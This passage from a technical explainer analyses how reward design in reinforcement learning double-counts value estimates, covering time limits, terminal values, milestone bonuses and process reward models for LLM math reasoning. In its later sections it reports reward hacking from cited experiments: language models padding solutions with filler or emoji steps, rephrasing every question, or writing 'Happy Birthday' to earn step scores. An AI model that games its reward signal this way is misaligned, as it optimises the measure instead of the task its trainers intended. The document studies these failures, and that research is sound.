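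The same question affects the practical advice in the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). For tasks in which flawed reasoning can still produce a correct answer, the survey recommends using process reward models and backing up scores by averaging or summing them rather than taking the maximum. An average of step scores stays on the same scale however long the solution is. A sum counts each step once if the steps are scored separately, but it counts the same future success repeatedly if each score forecasts that success. For tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, the survey recommends keeping the maximum, which becomes 1 as soon as one attempt passes and can't rise further.

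### When two paths lead to the same state

Different sequences of actions can lead to the same state, so the branches of a search may merge into a graph. A simulation that ends in a shared state can then affect the statistics of more than one path. This happens in *OptionZero*, where a bundle of moves leads to the same state as those moves taken one at a time. After each simulation, its program updates every step on all possible paths to the leaf to keep the visit counts and mean values consistent.

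A faulty program might record one simulation twice on the same step, which would be a statistical error. Suppose one simulation through A gives 9 and another gives 8. The correct mean is 8.5, but if the program records the 8 twice, the mean becomes 25/3, or about 8.3. The duplicate gives one result too much weight and makes the step look better explored than it is, which can distort the search's next choices. But a mean always lies between the smallest and largest results, so recording 8 or 9 repeatedly cannot produce a mean of 14.

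A programmer can tell the two errors apart by using exact leaf values in a tree like this one, where each action leads to a single path. Every simulation through A then returns 9, and the mean is 9 no matter how many times the program records each simulation. If the program adds a whole-episode forecast to the path reward, every simulation through A returns 14, and the mean stays at 14 however many simulations it runs.

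## Bootstrapped targets that credit a state twice

The one-step bootstrapped target, r + γV(s'), has the same form as the score of a one-step path in a tree search, with a leaf value at the end. But here the agent is still learning the leaf value from these same targets. If the target for a state is too high, the agent's estimate for that state rises, and so do the targets of all the states that lead to it.

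An agent in the corridor starts with a table of zeros, walks right in every episode, and sets each entry to its target. The correct values spread back from the goal by one cell per episode, as they did in the sweeps. From the second episode on, V(4) contains the whole reward for the goal, so the target for the step into cell 4 is 9 even though that step gives no reward.

A designer who watches only the first episode sees no credit for reaching cell 4 and may add a bonus for it. The agent would have learned to give that credit one episode later, and the bonus remains after it does. If the bonus is 9 and the agent keeps walking right, the target for cell 3 ends up at 18.

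### A bonus from the estimate the agent is learning

Suppose the program adds a bonus of β times the agent's current estimate for the next state. The target becomes

r + βV(s') + γV(s') = r + (γ + β)V(s')

This equals the ordinary target with no bonus and a discount factor of γ + β, so the updates are the same. A bonus from a fixed table of values also overweights the future, but by less. The table below compares the two for an agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, with γ = 0.9.

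| β | γ + β | Value with a bonus from the live estimate | Value with a bonus from a fixed, correct table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 100 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | grows without limit | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | grows without limit | 30 |

The live bonus compounds because it is a share of an estimate that already includes earlier bonuses. With β = 0.05, the first bonus is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per step, which raises the value to 15. Each time the program recomputes the bonus, the value rises again. The next bonus is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, which raises the value to 17.5, then the value rises to 18.75, and so on towards 20.

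With β = 0.1, the equation for the value is V = 1 + V, which has no solution, and each sweep adds 1 to the estimate. A smaller learning step slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With β = 0.2, the equation V = 1 + 1.1V has the solution −10, which can't be the value of an endless series of positive rewards. The updates also move away from −10, taking an estimate of 10 to 12, then 14.2, then 16.6. A programmer can recognise this fault by the gap between target and estimate, which normally shrinks during training but here stays at 1 when β = 0.1 and grows when β is larger.

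In the corridor, where a single reward ends the episode, a β of 0.05 is harmless because the agent still leaves cell 4 at once. The other cells have values of 9.5, 9.03 and 8.57. With β = 0.2, an agent in cell 4 compares 10 for leaving with 1.1 × 10 = 11 for staying. It stays, the estimated value of cell 4 rises to 11, and the next comparison favours staying by more.

A small β can still change a choice between prizes at different distances. If one prize gives 10 now and another gives 11.5 two steps later, the second is worth 9.3 at γ = 0.9, but a live bonus of β = 0.05 raises that to 10.4, more than the first. If the program also subtracts βV(s) and multiplies the bonus by γ, as in potential-based shaping, the value in the endless task settles at 10/1.05, or about 9.5, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

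### Bootstrapping from a state with no future

The goal of the corridor has a value of 0, so the target for the last step is 10. If the program bootstraps from the goal with an estimated value of 10, the target becomes 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Mixing two reward conventions also gives 19, but this error occurs under a single convention when the entry for the goal is wrong.

Ordinary training never corrects the goal's table entry, because the agent takes no steps from the goal. Some programs start every entry at a high number to encourage exploration, and the goal's entry then stays high. A neural network has no separate entry for the goal, so its output there depends on what it has learned about similar states. If it always gives the goal the same estimate as cell 4, the equation becomes V = 10 + 0.9V, and both estimates climb to 100, the value of receiving the 10 on every step forever.

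The standard remedy is a target with two cases. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues write it in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) as r alone when the environment ends the episode and r + γV(s') otherwise.

Without this rule, an agent may prefer the nearest ending to the best one. Suppose a door to the left of cell 1 ends the episode with a reward of 6. The agent in cell 1 should walk to the goal, which is worth 7.29. If the program bootstraps a value of 10 from both endings, it computes 6 + 9 = 15 for the door and 0.729 × 19, or about 13.9, for the goal. Both endings include the same false 9, but the agent reaches the door three steps sooner, so the 9 is discounted less there.

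Designers can also choose a terminal value other than 0 deliberately. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats the terminal value as a setting to tune. Its goal is to find the policy with the highest undiscounted total return, but practical algorithms usually need a discount factor below 1 to learn stably.

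In one example, the agent moves from a first state to a second at a cost of 1. From there it can go back for a reward of γ or end the episode at a cost of 1. With γ = 0.9, each lap loses 0.1 in total, so circling for ever loses an unlimited amount. Yet the discounted return from the first state favours circling, at −1, over ending, at −1.9. Adding a terminal value of 2/γ raises the return for ending to −0.1, so the right policy now ranks first. This is equivalent to changing the last reward from −1 to +1, so the designer has in effect added a reward for finishing.

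Yin and colleagues also prove a limit for deterministic environments in which every step gives the same positive reward r. If the terminal value is below r/(1 − γ), the discounted returns rank policies in the same order as the undiscounted totals. Above it, the order reverses. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9 the limit is 10, and an episode of n steps has a return of

10 + 0.9ⁿ × (terminal value − 10)

A longer episode is better when the bracket is negative and worse when it is positive. CartPole, a standard test in which the agent receives 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, is an environment of this kind. With a terminal value of 12, letting the pole fall on the first step is worth 11.8, while balancing it forever is worth 10. A terminal value can easily reach the limit by accident. If a network assigns a value of 10 to both a fallen pole and a balanced one, and the program bootstraps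 from it, every episode is worth 10 and the agent has no reason to keep the pole up.

### Time limits and futures that count zero times

Many training programs cut each episode off after a fixed number of steps and restart elsewhere so that the agent sees more varied situations. If the program treats the cut-off as a true ending, the target for the last step is r alone, which leaves out all later rewards. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, that target is 1 when it should be 10.

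The agent's estimate then averages over two kinds of visit, those at the cut-off and those before it. In an environment with a single state and a limit of T steps, one visit in T is at the cut-off, so

V = 1 + (1 − 1/T) × γV

The false endings lower the effective discount factor, whereas the live bonus raised it. A limit of 3 steps lowers the factor from 0.9 to 0.6 and the value from 10 to 2.5. Even a long limit can matter when γ is close to 1: with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 300 steps, the value falls from 100 to about 75. If the rewards are negative, the same mistake makes a state look better than it is, because the target leaves out later penalties.

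A time limit can also be part of the task. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can wait for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump gives 1, but each later step in the trap gives −1. With a real deadline, the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent can't learn this plan without access to the remaining time, so they include it in the state. Bootstrapping at a real deadline would also produce the wrong target. With γ = 0.9, the trap has a value of −10 if it lasts forever, so the target for the last jump would be 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, but the actual return is 1.

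The main small experiment by Pardo and colleagues uses a grid with two goals, with rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and episodes start in a random cell and stop after three steps. The agents learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.99. The standard agent treats cut-offs as endings and doesn't know the time. For this agent, the value of a cell not next to a goal is −1 plus two thirds of 0.99 times the best neighbouring value. The middle column below shows the values this formula gives for cells from which the agent heads to the larger goal.

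| Steps to the larger goal | Correct value with three steps left | Standard agent's estimate | Correct value with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

In the last row, the estimate for an agent four steps from the goal is 12. If the deadline is real, the agent can't reach the goal and should stay put, so the estimate is too high. If the cut-off is only a training convenience, the estimate is too low by more than 30.

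In the experiment, the standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it. An agent with a separate table for each time step went to the nearest goal when it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. A third agent used what Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, which means it bootstrapped from the last state at each cut-off. It learned to go to the goal worth 50 from anywhere, even though no training episode lasted more than three steps.

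The same pattern appeared in simulated robots trained with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, which adds distance but ends in a fall. An agent that didn't know the time and was trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying upright.

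Pardo and colleagues trained agents to hop without a deadline, using 300-step episodes, and tested them for up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at the cut-offs clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained on 1,000-step episodes. One agent kept hopping for the full million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a task that involved pushing a cube to a series of targets, an agent trained on 50-step episodes reached several targets in 1,000-step tests.

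Treating time-limit cut-offs as real endings also damages learning from stored experience. As an agent improves, it runs out of time in different situations, so old records contain endings in states where episodes no longer end. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, standard Q-learning got much worse as its memory grew. When it bootstrapped at the cut-offs, it learned faster, and the size of the memory made almost no difference.

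Many programs have worked despite ignoring the distinction. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, observations that indirectly reveal the time, and discount factors low enough to hide the error. Bootstrapping at a cut-off also requires a reliable value estimate there, which the agent can get only if other episodes explore the states beyond it.

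A planner can sometimes take that estimate from elsewhere. Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025), in *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, train a value function to guide a planner that schedules actions over time. The planner's search can continue without end, so they truncate the training episodes. The method they build on uses a target value of 0 at the cut-off. They replace it with an estimate from a symbolic heuristic, a formula that estimates the distance to the goal from the problem's description. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, the right value at the cut-off is −5, and a target of 0 would make the unfinished plan look as good as one that had reached the goal.

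### Two signals for two kinds of ending

Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, returns separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals after each step to distinguish the two kinds of ending. Its predecessor, Gym, combined them in a single "done" signal. To bootstrap at cut-offs, Pardo and colleagues had to remove Gym's default time limit and change their implementation of PPO.

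| Event | Terminated | Truncated | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | No | No | r + γV(s') |
| Agent reaches the goal | Yes | No | r |
| Training program stops the episode | No | Yes | r + γV(s') |

A program should stop bootstrapping only when an episode terminates, not when it is cut off. If it stops in both cases, its targets at cut-offs leave out future rewards. A program that ignores both events adds the goal's estimated value to the reward for reaching it. A deadline that is part of the task counts as a termination, provided the agent can observe the remaining time.

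The program also has to bootstrap from the state the agent had reached at the cut-off. Some training programs restart the environment immediately and return the first state of the new episode instead. If a cut-off comes as the agent enters cell 4 and the next episode starts in cell 1, a program that bootstraps from the returned state estimates the rest of the return as 7.29, the value of cell 1, when it should use 10, the value of cell 4.

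### One-time milestone bonuses

A milestone bonus is a reward for reaching a useful intermediate state for the first time. The agent can't collect it again by staying in that state, but the bonus can still give the milestone too much credit.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal gives a reward of 10. A short route reaches the goal on the third step, so it is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A detour passes a checkpoint on its second step and reaches the goal on the sixth, so it is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. The designer adds a bonus of 5 for the checkpoint because agents that pass it usually go on to reach the goal.

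Once the agent has learned the values, the checkpoint is worth 7.29, all of it from the goal. The target for the step into the checkpoint is therefore already 0.9 × 7.29, or 6.56, and the bonus raises it to 11.56. One step earlier, at the fork, the detour is worth 0.9 × 11.56, or about 10.4, so the agent takes it. Any bonus above about 2.44 is enough. More training won't change the choice, because the estimates are correct for the reward the designer wrote.

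A milestone bonus can favor a slower route even when every route must pass through the milestone. Suppose the agent needs a key to reach the goal. On one route it gets the key on the third step and reaches the goal on the fifth, for a discounted return of about 6.6. On the other it gets the key on the first step and reaches the goal on the sixth, for about 5.9. Adding a bonus of 5 for the key, also discounted, raises the totals to about 10.6 and 10.9, so the slower route now has the higher return.

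In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues interpret milestone bonuses as approximate potential-based shaping. They add a flag to the state for each milestone the agent reaches and define the potential as the sum of the bonuses received so far. Each bonus then equals the rise in potential, apart from the discount factor. They present this as an intuition and claim no guarantee. The approximation also omits the subtraction that exact shaping makes when the episode ends and the potential returns to 0. Even without discounting (γ = 1), a bonus of 5 therefore adds 5 to the return of every run that reaches the milestone.

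The objection doesn't apply to a milestone that the designer wants for its own sake, because that milestone deserves its reward. If the checkpoint is a house where the agent delivers medicine, the 5 stands for something that the goal's 10 doesn't include, so the detour's return is correctly 10.4 and the agent is right to take it. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a designer can't tell from the totals which one applies. A designer can distinguish them with Yudkowsky's test, which is to consider whether the milestone would still be worth reaching if the goal became unreachable. The medicine would still be worth delivering, but a key needed only for the goal would be worth nothing.

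A milestone bonus can also be useful when the designer doesn't want the milestone for its own sake. Without a bonus, the value estimates for the states leading to the goal stay at 0 until the agent reaches it, because bootstrapping has no reward to pass back. Until then, the bonus is the only credit the milestone gets. It becomes a second credit only after the agent starts reaching the goal.

### Milestone and per-step bonuses in trained agents

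Wang and colleagues ran experiments that include cases on both sides. They trained PPO agents on small grid puzzles and measured success over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. In the DoorKey puzzles, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward code for the last two columns, once without feedback and once with up to three rounds of revision after short trial runs.

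| Puzzle | No added reward | Hand-written bonuses | Model's first attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

On the larger DoorKey grid, agents almost never succeeded without extra reward, and hand-written bonuses solved the problem. The bonuses didn't help on the smaller grid. In FourRooms, where the agent only has to find a goal, every kind of added reward gave a lower average than no added reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonuses interfered with exploration.

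Repeatable bonuses caused the clearest failures. One reward function for the larger DoorKey grid gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could step forward for ever would collect 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while the puzzle's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Turning earns nothing, so walking in circles earns less than 2, but it can still compete with finishing. Wang and colleagues labelled 23 of the 49 reward functions that went through revision as having this kind of fault.

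They also follow one DoorKey run through its revisions. The first version gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, plus 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door. Holding the key for ever would be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. Agents trained briefly on this version succeeded 29 per cent of the time. The model then removed the repeated bonus and added a reward for reaching new parts of the grid, and success rose to 67 per cent. Larger milestone bonuses and further exploration rewards raised it to 78 per cent. The final version dropped the continuing exploration rewards and penalised the agent for standing still too long, and success reached 99 per cent.

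This sequence fits the algebra but doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated bonus, because every revision changed something else too. The final figure also comes from 3,000 episodes of training, while the earlier ones come from trials of 500 episodes.

Warnings about repeated bonuses seem to help. In KeyCorridor, a harder puzzle, revision with only the success rate and average reward as feedback led to 11.5 per cent success. When the prompt also listed common faults, beginning with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, success was 70.7 per cent. The list also covered misread action codes and bonuses that were too small, so again the gain can't be credited to the warning about per-step bonuses alone.

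In a later comparison, every model received a full description of the puzzle's interface and the advice to prefer one-time milestones. On the larger DoorKey grid, first attempts by Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro led to average success rates of 79.2, 91.1 and 99.5 per cent. Revision gave no statistically reliable improvement for any of them. None of these comparisons changes only whether a bonus repeats, so they don't measure how much of the failure comes from repetition.

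## Training experiments with step rewards for language models

In the grid puzzles, each bonus was a line of code, so a designer could check whether it repeated. When a language model writes out a solution to a math problem, its step rewards usually come from a second neural network, the process reward model. Whether those rewards count a future success more than once depends on what this model has learned to predict.

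A checker gives the task's own reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a partial solution is its chance of leading to a correct final answer, as in the tree searches with such a reward.

### Labels for correctness and labels for success

A process reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Its trainers replace the output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the network on many partial solutions, each with a label for its latest step, until the number predicts the label.

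People can label each step by reading it and marking it right or wrong, as they did for PRM800K. A program can also label a step by having a language model finish the solution from there several times and checking the answers. The human labels show whether the step is correct, while the program's labels estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from that step.

A step's correctness can differ from the model's chance of success after taking it, and only the chance of success is a value estimate. Restating the question is correct but doesn't bring the answer closer. An arithmetic slip is incorrect, but a model that checks its work may still succeed 60 per cent of the time. A valid first step in a hopeless method is correct but has a low chance of success.

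The name "process reward model" covers both kinds. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, describe theirs as judging whether the steps so far are correct, but they train it on completions. For each step, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B-Instruct writes eight completions, and the step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. If a single completion succeeds with probability p, the label is positive with probability

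1 − (1 − p)⁸

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 0.34 for p = 0.05, 0.57 for p = 0.1 and 0.94 for p = 0.3. The label therefore estimates the value of a policy that gets eight attempts and needs only one to succeed, so most steps that are not hopeless get a high score.

### What happened when the scores were summed

Gao and colleagues used these scores to train a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with PPO. The reward was 5 for a correct answer and the step's score (at most 1) for each step, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

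| Reward during training | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Success only | 30.58 |
| Success and a learned score for the whole answer | 30.57 |
| Success and summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Success and normalised step scores | 29.66, later 12.36 |
| Success and step scores with the Clip rule | 30.30 |
| Success and step scores with the Delta rule | 30.68 |
| Success and step scores with Clip, then Delta | 31.44 |

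The 11.16 figure is from the end of the first pass through the training questions, because accuracy fell further in later passes. Results for the normalised scores are from the second and fifth passes, and the other trained models had five passes.

When trained on summed step scores, the model learned to pad its solutions. In one example, it wrote sensible steps with scores from 0.98 down to 0.93, then added steps of a single word or an emoji. These still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole response had a return of 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

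This is the same failure as the agent loitering in cell 4. The labels describe what Qwen2-7B-Instruct could achieve from a partial solution, so the model being trained can score highly without finishing. If the scores instead measured the trained model's own chance of success, a model that never answered would score zero.

The learned score for the whole answer also predicts success, which the checker already rewards, but it did no harm. Each response receives this score only once, so the extra credit doesn't grow with the number of steps.

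Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies on artificially padded solutions: subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps. With either remedy, some forms of repetition could still score higher than the original solution.

### How the Delta rule telescopes

The Delta rule pays differences between neighbouring scores. Let c₁, c₂, … be the scores in a solution of K steps. Step k receives cₖ − cₖ₊₁, the next-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives only the success reward. From step k onwards, the step rewards add up to

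(cₖ − cₖ₊₁) + (cₖ₊₁ − cₖ₊₂) + … + (c_K₋₂ − c_K₋₁) + c_K₋₁ = cₖ

Each step is therefore credited with its own score once, plus the success reward. The cancellation requires γ = 1. With discounting, the rule would have to assign step k a reward of cₖ − γcₖ₊₁.

Potential-based shaping has the opposite sign from Delta. Its reward for a step is the score after that step minus the score before it, while Delta's is the score after that step minus the score after the next one. The table compares them for a four-step solution, leaving out the success reward. For shaping, the potential is 0.5 before the first step and 0 at the end. Each return covers the rewards from that step to the end.

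| Step | Score | Return with summed scores | Delta reward | Delta return | Shaping reward | Shaping return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The shaping return is minus the potential before the step, whatever the model writes next. The Delta return is the score after the step, which depends on what the model writes, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't cover Delta. Delta trains the model to choose high-scoring steps as well as to reach correct answers, much like a planner that looks one step ahead.

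The rule also leaves a small incentive for padding. PPO credits a step with rewards from that step onwards, on the assumption that the model can no longer affect earlier rewards. Under Delta, the model can still affect the previous step's reward, because the reward for step k − 1 contains −cₖ, which depends on step k. Suppose the model is ready to write its final step and earn 5 for a correct answer. If it first writes a filler step with a score of 0.9, the return from the filler step is 5.9. The matching −0.9 goes to the step before, so PPO doesn't count it against the filler step. The update can therefore favour adding a step over finishing, even though padding can't increase the return of the whole solution.

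The Clip rule removes this incentive. It subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0, so most steps get a reward of 0 and poor steps get a negative one. Applying Clip before Delta gave the highest accuracy in the experiment. However, the gain over Delta alone was 0.76 points, which is too small to confirm the explanation.

The benefit over the success reward alone was also small. Delta's lead of 0.10 points equals five of the 5,000 test problems. Across six models, adding step scores with Clip and Delta changed MATH accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points compared with training on success alone. The gains were larger, from 0.41 to 1.84 points, when the models sampled their answers at random.

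### The case for rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step reward should measure the change in the chance of success (the advantage) rather than the chance itself (the action value Q). They begin with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps and retains the best results.

In their example, the search keeps two partial solutions. A candidate step from one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a candidate from the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q can still favour the harmful step if it starts from a better position. If the chance falls from 0.60 to 0.55 in one solution and rises from 0.30 to 0.50 in the other, the search keeps the first and may drop the second.

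If the numbers are exact and the model will finish the solution without further search, keeping the partial solution with the 0.55 is correct. The argument for progress therefore depends on exploration. A search that can keep only a few partial solutions may do better if it keeps one that is improving, because continued search can take that solution further than the model would alone.

Setlur and colleagues rank candidates by Q + αA, where A is an advantage and α a weight. If both terms describe the same policy and α is 1, the harmful step in the example scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the helpful one scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The sum counts the latest step's advantage twice, since Q already includes it, but this overlap is deliberate and limited to one step.

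### Why the policy's own advantage adds nothing

The same sum appears in their training method. A policy-gradient algorithm makes each sampled step more or less likely according to a weight, and with a success reward alone that weight is Q for the current policy. Setlur and colleagues add αA. If the advantage also belongs to the current policy, then

Q + αA = (1 + α)A + V(s)

V(s) is the same for every possible next step, so on average it has no effect on the update. The remaining terms give 1 + α times the update from the success reward alone, so the extra term is equivalent to a larger learning step.

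They therefore compute the advantage under a separate policy, which they call the prover. A useful prover has different chances of success after good and bad steps. One option is a policy that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ, where Q is the model's chance of success in one attempt. If a step raises Q from 0.1 to 0.3, the prover's advantage depends on K.

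| Attempts, K | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With 32 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds whether it starts before or after the step, so the step gets little credit. In beam search with Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, K = 4 attempts worked better than 2 or 32. The prover can also be weaker than the model being trained. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and 9B models.

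The prover's advantages must not be summed over later steps like ordinary rewards, because from any step onwards the sum telescopes to the final result minus the prover's value before that step. Summing them would only increase the weight of the success reward, whichever prover supplied the scores. In Setlur and colleagues' update, each step receives only its own advantage, which lets the prover influence the model's choices.

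On MATH, this method improved accuracy by more than 7 per cent over training with outcome rewards alone, and the 2B model needed about a sixth as much training to reach the same accuracy. The comparison shows that advantages from a suitable prover can help, but it doesn't measure the damage from using values as step rewards, because the baseline used only outcome rewards.

### The model that rephrased every question

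In an appendix to *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues describe replacing the prover's advantage with its Q-value. In several training runs, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". They write that it failed to recover from this habit and find better solutions. One of the four printed examples still reaches the right answer, 5n + 10 for the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n.

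Rephrasing a question leaves a strong prover's chance of success almost unchanged. If that chance is 0.9 before and after the step, the step has a Q of 0.9 and an advantage of 0, so using Q as the reward gives the model a large positive reward for a step that makes no progress.

This resembles loitering, but the update formula does not add up later scores. Replacing the advantage A with Q only adds the prover's value of the current state, which is the same for every possible next step. Setlur and colleagues note that the two rewards are therefore equivalent in an idealised update that considers every possible step, but a real algorithm samples only a few. If the sampled steps have Q values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, an update using Q makes all three more likely, including the bad one, and steps that happen to be sampled often can come to dominate. Subtracting the state's value of 0.9 gives advantages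 of 0.05, 0 and −0.3, so an update using A strengthens the good step and weakens the bad one. Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit of using advantages to lower variance in the updates.

The Delta rule gives each step similar credit, its own value score plus the success reward, but Gao and colleagues saw no such failure. This is possibly because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average return from each state and subtracts that prediction. The subtraction turns a value score into something close to an advantage.

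### A collapse with correctness labels

Training on summed step scores can collapse even when the scores are based on correctness labels rather than value estimates. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K. The model gave wrong steps negative scores, but training on the sum of its scores still collapsed.

In one of their examples, the model writes three steps of planning and then six steps of a solution that goes wrong. The third column is the return under summation, and the last is the return under their method, PURE, which replaces the sum with the lowest score and gives no credit to later steps.

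| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
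| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summation makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, even when the solution steps are correct. Over many examples, the model learns to plan and never solve anything. Under the minimum rule, a wrong solution counts against every step up to the worst one. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores most of the weight.

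Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average accuracy on five math tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3 per cent using step scores alone, compared with 48.3 for training on success alone. Adding success rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the minimum rule's average to 53.3 per cent. Adding them to the summed scores didn't prevent the collapse.

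Even with the minimum rule, the model trained on step scores alone began to exploit a different weakness at step 270. Models trained this way ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer gives these responses high scores because it processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow.

### What caused the collapses

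There are three possible explanations. The trainers may have counted value estimates as rewards, they may have rewarded length by giving extra steps positive scores, or the scorer may have made mistakes that the model learned to exploit.

Double counting can't be the whole explanation, because each correctness score measures one step and is included in the sum once. Summing these scores rewards correct steps rather than correct answers. A network trained on correctness may also learn to recognise solutions that are likely to succeed, so its scores could partly predict success. But the table from PURE shows how the sum goes wrong even if they don't.

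When scores are value estimates, double counting and the reward for length are closely linked. Suppose each score is the model's exact chance of success. On average, that chance stays the same over later steps, so the expected sum of K scores is K times the current chance. If every solution has the same number of steps, the sum ranks next steps correctly, just as the inflated totals correctly ranked two corridors of equal length. The ranking fails when the model can change the number of steps. With Gao and colleagues' weights, a 90 per cent chance of success in four steps is worth 4.5 + 3.6 = 8.1, while a 60 per cent chance in ten steps is worth 3 + 6 = 9.

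Their Clip rule supports the explanation based on positive scores. It still sums the scores, but no step can add a positive amount, and training didn't collapse. Since the rule also sets most scores to 0, it leaves few forecasts to double count, so it doesn't rule out the other explanation. Normalising the scores didn't stop accuracy from falling to 12.36 per cent by the fifth pass.

Cheng and colleagues also found the opposite failure, again apparently caused by the number of steps. They tried a version of PURE that subtracted the average step score of other responses at every step. When two responses had equal total scores, this penalised the one with more steps. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single very long step.

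Scorer error clearly explains the "Happy Birthday" responses, but it is a weaker explanation for the early collapse. With the same scorer, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps under the minimum rule. The scorer was also good at selecting answers, raising accuracy on MATH from 42.4 per cent for one attempt to 62.6 per cent when it chose among 1,024 attempts. A positive score for filler can also be correct. If a capable model could ignore the emoji and still finish the solution, an accurate value estimate after the emoji would be high, so improving the scorer's accuracy wouldn't remove the incentive to add filler.

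The evidence best supports positive rewards for steps that do not advance the solution as the common cause. Using a value estimate as a reward is one way to produce them. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each kept the same kind of scorer but changed how its scores were combined. Their results show that the way scores are combined matters, but separating the causes requires changing other factors one at a time.

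| Change, with the scores still summed | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Give every solution the same number of steps | Whether the model must be able to add steps |
| Replace the trained scorer with fresh completions at every step | Whether scorer error is necessary |
| Label the same steps for correctness or for success, with equal average scores | Whether forecasts do extra harm |

The last comparison is the most relevant to confusing reward with value. If both versions collapsed at the same rate, forecasts would be no worse than other positive scores. If only the version with success labels collapsed, double counting would be the better explanation. Setlur and colleagues used a small artificial task that would suit this test. A model had to produce a string of ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five, and the researchers could estimate values very accurately by running more than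 100 completions.

### Training a scorer on values and their changes

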